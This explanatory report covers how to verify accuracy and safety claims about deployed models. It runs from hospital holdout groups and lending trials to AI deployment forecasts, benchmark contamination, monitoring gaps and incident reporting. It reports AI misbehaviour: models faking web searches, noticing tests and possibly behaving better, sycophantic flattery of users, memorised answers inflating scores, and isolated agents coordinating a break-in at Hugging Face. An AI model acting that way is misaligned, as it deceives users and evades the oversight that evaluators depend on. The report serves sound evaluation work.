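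The main assumption is that holdout patients get the care they would have had without the model. A doctor who sees scores for half of her patients may learn what makes a score high and apply that knowledge to the other half. Randomizing whole hospitals or practices instead of individual patients largely prevents this, but it requires more patients for the same precision, and patients' care then depends on where they live.

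The smaller the benefit, the larger the holdout group needed to detect it. In the warning model example, events occur in 10.5% of patients without warnings and 5.5% with them. If the hospital holds out one patient in ten, it needs about 310 holdout patients for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at a 5% risk of a false positive. About 16 of those patients will have an event that a warning would have prevented. If the warnings lowered the rate by only one percentage point, the hospital would need about 8,100 holdout patients.

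When the purpose is retraining, a larger group gives a more accurate new model but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

cost = (n × cost per person without a score) + ((N − n) × cost per person with a score trained on n people)

where N is the population and n is the size of the holdout group. The second cost per person falls as n grows, at first quickly and then slowly, so some intermediate n is best. They also prove that as the population grows, the total cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), if the hospital also updates the model more often. A population 1,000 times as large would then have about 100 times the cost. If the hospital never updates the model, or retrains it on patients whom the scores have affected, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population. The proof assumes that patients' risks drift gradually and that errors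 in the score translate directly into worse care.

The ethical objection to holdout groups is that doctors withhold a useful tool from some patients, usually without asking them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, think this can be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish model that helps family doctors see who may need emergency hospital care in the next year, because the danger is rarely immediate and doctors have many other sources of information. But Chislett and colleagues consider withholding the Epic Sepsis Model a gross violation of research ethics, because a missed warning could kill someone within hours. Asking for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because very sick patients can't freely give it, and volunteers differ from other patients, which would bias the results.

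The usual reply is that not having a holdout group also harms people, because the scores can become less accurate for everybody, while a holdout group limits the loss to a few. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this argument fails where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable.

When a model is new, a better reply is that nobody yet knows whether the holdout patients are losing anything. In the example with groups A and B, the holdout patients would all get treatment, and 60% of them would survive, compared with 45% of the others. A trial with about 170 patients in each arm would probably detect this difference. The original Epic model missed two thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan, so a hospital couldn't assume its alerts saved lives. This reply no longer works once a trial has shown that a model helps, and Ansari and colleagues reasonably object to withholding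 such a model at random forever.

### A randomised trial in Wales

The PRISM trial in Wales directly tested the benefit of a model. PRISM estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year, and its developers had checked its predictions on data about 300,000 people. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues introduced it in 32 family practices with about 230,000 patients (*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, 2018). The trial used a *stepped wedge* design, in which all practices start without the model and get it in random order. Every practice eventually gets the model, which partly answers the ethical objection to withholding it. Comparing practices with and without the model in the same month helps to separate its effect from seasonal changes.

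Emergency admissions, which PRISM was meant to reduce, rose by about 1%, and the cost of care rose by £76 per patient per year (95% interval £46 to £106). Comparing scores with admissions could not have shown this harm, because extra admissions among high-risk patients would have made the scores look more accurate.

The result doesn't prove that the scores did harm. When practices got the software, a separate payment scheme also required them to start reviewing high-risk patients, so the trial measured the combined effect. Staff logged in only about eight times per practice, though many printed lists. Patients who answered a survey reported slightly better physical health after the change, but fewer than half replied. Even so, the trial gave the health service good reason to doubt that an accurate model would reduce admissions.

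Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are also expensive and can take years, by which time the developer may have updated the model. The developer can then claim a benefit only for the version in the trial, unless it has evidence that the update did not change the relevant decisions.

### Approving rejected applicants at random

Lenders face a simpler form of the same gap because of selective labels. A lender can fill it by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approves one in 20 of them, each one counts as 20 applicants when the lender calculates accuracy.

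The German lender Kreditech did something close to this. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring (2019)* describes the lender's data on 59,593 applications for small loans, including 1,967 from customers who got a loan without any scoring. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those who had passed the usual checks. If they resembled the other applicants, of whom the lender accepted 69%, then the rejected applicants would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones. The usual checks therefore separated good risks from bad, which the lender couldn't have confirmed from accepted loans alone.

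Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues also had a sample of randomly approved loans for *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). They found that guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid improved scorecards only modestly, and that correcting the way lenders evaluate scorecards was much more promising. For a published accuracy claim, a small random sample may therefore be more useful than an elaborate method for filling in missing outcomes.

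The method works only if loan officers approve every randomly selected applicant, on the same terms as other borrowers. If they quietly turn down the least promising ones, the bias returns. The lender also has to accept some losses. Suppose it approves 400 applicants from a band with a predicted default rate of 12%, and that each default costs $2,000 and each repaid loan earns $150. If the prediction is right, the lender would see about 48 defaults and lose about $43,000, and it could estimate the band's default rate to within about three percentage points. If the true rate is only 3%, it would see about 12 defaults and make about $34,000.

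The ethical objection here is that the loans may hurt the applicants who receive them, since a person who can't repay ends up with debts and a worse credit record, whereas a hospital's holdout group goes without something that may help. One reply is that the existing rule may wrongly exclude people who would repay, and that they can't show it unless someone lends to them. The lender can also keep the loans small and leave out applicants who clearly couldn't afford the payments. It then learns nothing about those applicants, so its accuracy claim shouldn't include them. Even a perfect sample measures only whether people repay. To claim that the loans benefit borrowers, the lender would have to compare the later finances of applicants it approved at random with those of similar applicants it turned down.

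## General-purpose AI models: why test results and behaviour in use differ

Unlike lenders, developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, seldom learn how their models' answers turned out, so they rely heavily on tests before release. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show that even careful tests can give a wrong picture of the system people end up using.

### Test prompts and real conversations

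Developers usually look for misbehaviour by writing difficult prompts or reusing ones on which earlier models failed. This helps them find weaknesses but is a poor way to estimate how often users will encounter them. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of the hard prompts and in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, while a new version misbehaves on 10% of the hard prompts and in 2 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. The new version does better on the test but misbehaves twice as often in ordinary use.

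Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast the rate in ordinary use. They work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and could replay real conversations through a model before its release:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, from users who let OpenAI use their data.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply.
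3. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast.
4. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compared the two rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

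In 13 cases, a misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted 7, about as many as guessing would.

The forecast that rates will stay the same as the previous model's is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer to the real rate than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were no more accurate on average. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know beforehand which categories will change, so the replays seem most useful as a warning of large changes. Where behaviour is stable, the previous model's measured rate is at least as good a forecast.

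The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If OpenAI had published a claim of "fewer than 5 in 100,000", the forecast would have supported it, but the real rate would have been about seven times the claimed limit.

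To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the users and the model were the same as in real use, any gap between the replay and real use had to come from the replay set-up. Differences in the set-up explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the difference it suspects was the main cause.

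Even a perfect forecast would give only an average, because rates also change while a model is in use. In the median category, they varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model after release.

A model may also recognise an artificial test and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and decide whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also checked how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its conduct.

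| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% |

The middle column shows how easy the tests are to recognise when someone asks, but the right-hand column suggests that the model usually wasn't thinking about whether it was being tested, or at least didn't write it down. The figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed when it did notice. They are still a good reason to distrust a low misbehaviour rate on the scheming tests, where the model mentioned being tested in more than a quarter of cases.

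A replay is harder for an *agent*, a model that acts by running commands or editing files, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. The researchers therefore had another model simulate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model also had access to the original session, the code and past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

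Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category about 64% of the time. An outside researcher could use this method to notice large problems, but hardly to confirm a precise claim.

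### Failures too rare for a test to show

If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a case. A test with no failures can still support a claim about the failure rate, but only up to a limit. By the *rule of three*, after n tests without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The rule follows from the chance of getting a clean result:

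1. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still compatible | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
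|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 10 |

A developer with 10,000 clean tests can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. A single failure in those tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit after a clean result doubles to 6 in 10,000, which is one more reason to check judge models against human labels. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use.

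Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by measuring how likely it is to produce a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, p. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses in a test may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Much of the risk in use comes from the few prompts with the highest p, and a larger set of prompts will include worse ones. They measure p for every prompt in a small test, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend it to estimate the highest p in a larger set. On that line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log of the highest p by the same factor.

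Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast is that it will keep doing so:

| Number of prompts | Expected p of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180 |
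| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 1 in 50 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts came that close. But the average miss, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

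Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. They also assumed that prompts after deployment come from the same source as the test prompts. People who try to misuse a model adapt to its refusals, so the forecasts are of little use for predicting deliberate misuse.

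*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance weighting to estimate how likely a model is to give an unsafe answer to a single prompt. The method creates an unsafe version of the model, samples its answers, and counts each one according to how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a developer taking 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one unsafe answer.

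Developers can also split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer of more than 1,000 words. Among prompts like those, one in ten produces more than 5,000 words, and among prompts like those, one in ten produces more than 20,000. The chance of an answer over 20,000 words is then 1 in 1,000, but the developer never had to find anything rarer than 1 in 10. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach, with as few as 200 evaluations, to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the paper warns that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

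These methods reduce the number of samples a developer needs, but they don't make the prompts more realistic. The rule of three is cruder, but for a claim about ordinary users, a large random sample of real conversations is easier to defend than an extrapolation, at least until the claimed rate is too low to check with a sample of practical size.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Claude, the family of models made by Anthropic. The models' names stayed the same, and so did the models themselves. The faults were in the systems that run them. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives the details:

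- From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
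- Also from 25 August, a change to the code that chooses the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration.

Users complained, but Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. It made its first fixes between 2 and 4 September, about four weeks after the first fault. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could still pass. The faults also had different symptoms on different types of hardware, which made the complaints look contradictory. Anthropic's privacy rules made examples harder to find because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

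Such a fault is hard to see in an average score. Suppose a model normally fails on 10% of test questions, and a fault raises this to 20% for the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall failure rate rises to 11.6%, and a developer needs about 2,300 graded answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If it affects 0.8%, the overall rate rises to only 10.08%, and the same chance of detection takes nearly 900,000 answers. Even then, the test has to run on the faulty servers. A user whose requests kept going to a faulty server would notice much sooner. This happened to some people because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

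Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company relied on broad evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. His objection was reasonable for the compiler fault, because a unit test could check that the most likely word is never dropped without judging the quality of an answer.

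In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning by default, to cut delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug then repeated at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
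| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, which programmers use to call the models directly. Someone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through the API would have got the usual scores, while people using the same model in Claude Code got worse results. A performance claim that names only the model can therefore be true when the model is used through the API but false when it is used in a product.

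Anthropic had tested the instruction about short answers for several weeks without seeing any harm, and found the 3% drop only when it ran broader tests after the complaints. It missed the bug because many of its staff didn't use the public version of the tool, and because an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions even when they tested that version. Anthropic shortened the reasoning deliberately. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, but it judged the time saved to be worth the loss and told users about the change.

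Outsiders could detect a change from their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing the code first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. Such records are useful because customers usually can't see a change of server or settings. But they don't identify the cause, since the customer's own tasks may also have changed.

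### User ratings as a training signal

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed at pleasing users. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why checks before release did not stop the update.

To train such a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting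 sycophancy.

For example, when a user asks about a bad business plan, the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer as long as ratings count for less than a third of the total. Above that, it favours the flattering one, even though each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same.

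OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and released the update.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because one of its measures was how often users gave a thumbs-up, which OpenAI had just trained the model to increase. If people tend to like flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the test, and a larger A/B test would only have measured that bias more precisely. This is a form of performativity, since the model's answers shape the ratings that OpenAI then uses to judge and retrain it.

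OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it on 25 April. By 27 April it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and the next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it said that it would:

- test for sycophancy before releases;
- let problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when the A/B test looks good;
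- give more weight to expert testers, and let some volunteers try certain updates early;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes address the failure fairly directly, although the new sycophancy test can catch only the kinds of sycophancy someone thought to include. The explanation of the cause also relies on OpenAI's own early analysis. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed the earlier changes one at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

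### Model outputs and test questions in later training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, and more and more of that text comes from earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate over successive generations when each is trained on the output of earlier ones, which they called *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first, and later generations produce repetitive or meaningless text.

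Rare content can be lost because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose 1 in 1,000 documents is about a rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Once that happens, no later model in the chain can learn about the disease from its predecessor.

In this example, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In practice, developers can keep the old data and add to it, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that this makes a large difference. The simplest case is a "model" that only estimates an average from N values. Let E be its average squared error when it learns from real data.

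- If each generation learns only from N values produced by the previous one, it adds a new error of the same size. After 100 generations the squared error is 100 × E, so the typical error is ten times as large as at the start.
- If every generation learns from all the data so far, the new values make up only 1/k of the data in generation k, and add only E/k² to the squared error. The total is E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65 × E, so the typical error grows by less than 30%, however long the process continues.

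Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for linear regression and found the same pattern in experiments with language models. The question isn't entirely settled, because people define collapse differently. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), showed that making even 1% of the training data synthetic can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both results can be true, since an error can stay below a limit without shrinking to zero. Developers also select and filter the generated text they use, and neither analysis fully accounts for this.

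Model collapse can make an accuracy claim false when a developer retrains a model and keeps the old figure. It can't make a claim about an existing model false, because that model doesn't change. An average score could hide the damage from retraining, since performance drops first on rare topics, which make up little of the test.

Test questions can also enter the training data. This is called *contamination*, and it makes scores too high. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. The model must fix a bug from a description, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and most leading developers then reported their scores on it. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting its scores.

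OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model didn't reliably solve. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a specific function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description left out. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, but these 82 alone make up 16% of the full set.

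OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question other models about the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact problem details for at least some of the problems. In one case, Gemini did so given only the problem's reference number.

The two faults push the score in opposite directions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. But a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a flawed test by using the name the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for about six percentage points of its score. In one of them, the model recalled the software's relevant release notes in its reasoning. A developer could therefore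 have raised a model's score by several points without making the model any better at programming.

Scores can also rise because models have better tools. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it gives models on this test, and their scores rose significantly. Even when a score is correct, solutions that pass the test may not be good enough for real use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of the software projects review solutions that had passed, and concluded that the maintainers would not accept many of them into the projects (METR, 2026). A claim that a model "solves 80% of real software problems" would therefore be false, regardless of what the model remembered from its training.

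OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination, though still some. It also recommended tests that their authors keep private. Secrecy protects the questions, but it makes the scores harder for outsiders to check, and someone has to keep writing new questions as the old ones leak.

### What practitioners find hard to monitor

In March 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a survey of these problems under the number AI 800-4. For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted quotations from the workshops by topic. From the papers and quotations came six categories of monitoring, shown here with possible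 examples:

| Category | What it checks | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A model pretends to have searched the web |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Requests go to the wrong servers |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality output | A model flatters its users |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | A new attack gets past the safeguards |
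| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | A lender can't give the legally required reasons for a refusal |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system is good for people in general | Many people follow the same bad advice about debt |

The most basic gap practitioners named was a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another said that nobody knows what the plan is once a monitor finds something odd. Different uses need different measures, so it is hard to build one tool for all uses. Participants also said that measuring uncertainty is underappreciated, and even ignored.

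Many of the people responsible for monitoring a system couldn't see enough of it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know what data the model was trained on or when the supplier changes it, while the supplier may not know how the company uses it. Privacy makes this worse, as it did for Anthropic's engineers, because the conversations that would reveal a fault may also contain a user's private information. Contracts with business customers can also prevent developers from sharing any logs.

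According to NIST, there is also too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time, and there are few methods for detecting deceptive behaviour and no agreed measures of whether a system benefits people. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the published papers, which may mean that researchers are neglecting them. This is weak evidence, because the number of quotations depends on who attended the workshops and what they chose to discuss. The survey took place while OpenAI was dealing with its sycophantic update, which people may have been thinking about.

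Monitoring also takes money and computing power, companies struggle to hire people who can do it, and competition pushes them to release new versions before monitoring of the old ones is ready. Several participants wanted a better way to learn from each other's failures. One asked how companies could share information about incidents across the industry, another still didn't know where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and a third complained that current efforts depend heavily on which incidents reach the news.

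## What incident reports can and cannot show

Participants in the NIST workshops wanted companies to share information about failures, but reporting schemes differ in what they count as a failure. An *incident* is an event in which a system causes harm or contributes to it. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, and a *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine. If she takes that dose and falls ill, that is an incident, but if her pharmacist catches the error, it is a near miss. The chatbot's tendency to misplace decimal points is a hazard even before anyone asks it about a dose.

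An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by *exposure*, the amount of use in which incidents could have happened, such as miles, loans or conversations. If a chatbot has 12 serious failures in its first 2 million uses and 30 in the next 6 million, the count has more than doubled but the rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 per 100,000. Often only the developer knows the exposure, so even a journalist with a complete list of incidents couldn't calculate the rate.

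### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot has at most 1 serious failure per 100,000 uses. After 2 million uses, the claim allows 20 failures, and the developer has received 12 reports. Whether the claim holds depends on how many failures people didn't report:

| Share of failures reported | Failures | Rate per 100,000 | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0.6 | Holds |
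| 60% | 20 | 1.0 | Just holds |
| One in three | 36 | 1.8 | Fails |
| One in ten | 120 | 6.0 | Fails |

Even if people report every failure, the evidence is only just sufficient. Twelve failures in 2 million uses are compatible with a rate of up to 0.97 per 100,000 at 95% confidence. A developer that publishes the observed rate of 0.6 per 100,000 without estimating the share of failures reported is assuming that people reported all of them, as in the first row of the table.

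*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate that share. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. It works for incident reports if there are two separate sources:

1. The developer has 12 reports and a regulator has 10. Three failures appear on both lists.
2. The developer's list therefore contains 3 of the regulator's 10 failures, which suggests that it contains about 30% of all failures.
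3. If 12 is 30% of the total, there were about 12 / 0.3 = 40 failures.

As a formula:

estimated total = (reports in source A × reports in source B) / reports in both

Forty failures in 2 million uses is a rate of 2 per 100,000, twice what the developer claimed. The estimate is rough because it depends on only three matches. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% interval runs from about 24 to 71 failures. The estimate also depends on recognising when two reports describe the same failure, which is difficult if the reports are anonymous. If there were four matches and the developer missed one, the correct estimate would be 30 instead of 40.

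The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false. A failure that puts someone in hospital is more likely than a minor one to reach both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If people who complain to the developer don't also tell the regulator, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

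Neither list can contain failures that nobody noticed. If another 40 users followed bad advice and never found out it was bad, the true total would be 80, but the estimate would still be 40. For chatbots, the estimate is therefore probably too low more often than too high. In this example, the developer hardly needs the estimate, because the two lists already contain 19 different failures and the claim is false if as few as two more went unreported.

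### Failures that nobody was measuring

People can report problems that no monitor was set up to measure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic's tests missed the faults in its servers, but users noticed something was wrong in both cases. In late 2025, a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing its stopped school buses. Crash statistics could not have revealed this problem because the cars hadn't hit any children. Waymo recalled its software to correct the problem.

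A single incident can also refute a claim that something cannot happen. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Any claim that the agents couldn't work together or get into another company's systems was therefore false.

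No number of clean tests could have proved such a claim, because they only put an upper limit on the failure rate, by the rule of three. But one incident is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The break-in could count as one failure or as 700, but the agents acted together, so they shouldn't be treated as 700 independent trials.

Investigators have to find the cause of an incident to prevent a repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish, including which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner.

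### Who must report, and what the public learns

The main schemes differ widely:

| Scheme | Who reports | What | How fast | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases | No duty to publish reports |
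| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | Makers and operators | Crashes involving injury or property damage | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for others | Individual reports, with some details withheld |
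| US device reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and, for manufacturers, malfunctions that could cause them | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | Edited reports in a searchable database |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, voluntarily | Near misses and hazards | No deadline, but 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | Selected reports without names |

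The FDA's list is the only compulsory one that clearly includes malfunctions that haven't yet hurt anyone. It is better suited to pumps that stop working than to models that miss a disease, because a doctor may never learn of the miss. The crash order gives outsiders the most useful data, since they can count individual crashes and, if the company publishes its mileage, calculate crashes per mile.

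The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", have had to report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act's *Article 73* (2024) covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. It requires a provider to report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. According to the training company AI CERTs, the Commission's draft guidance sets shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure.

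Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says it applies from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the rules for classifying systems as high-risk now start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, it is hard to see which providers would have to report, so there are no results to assess.

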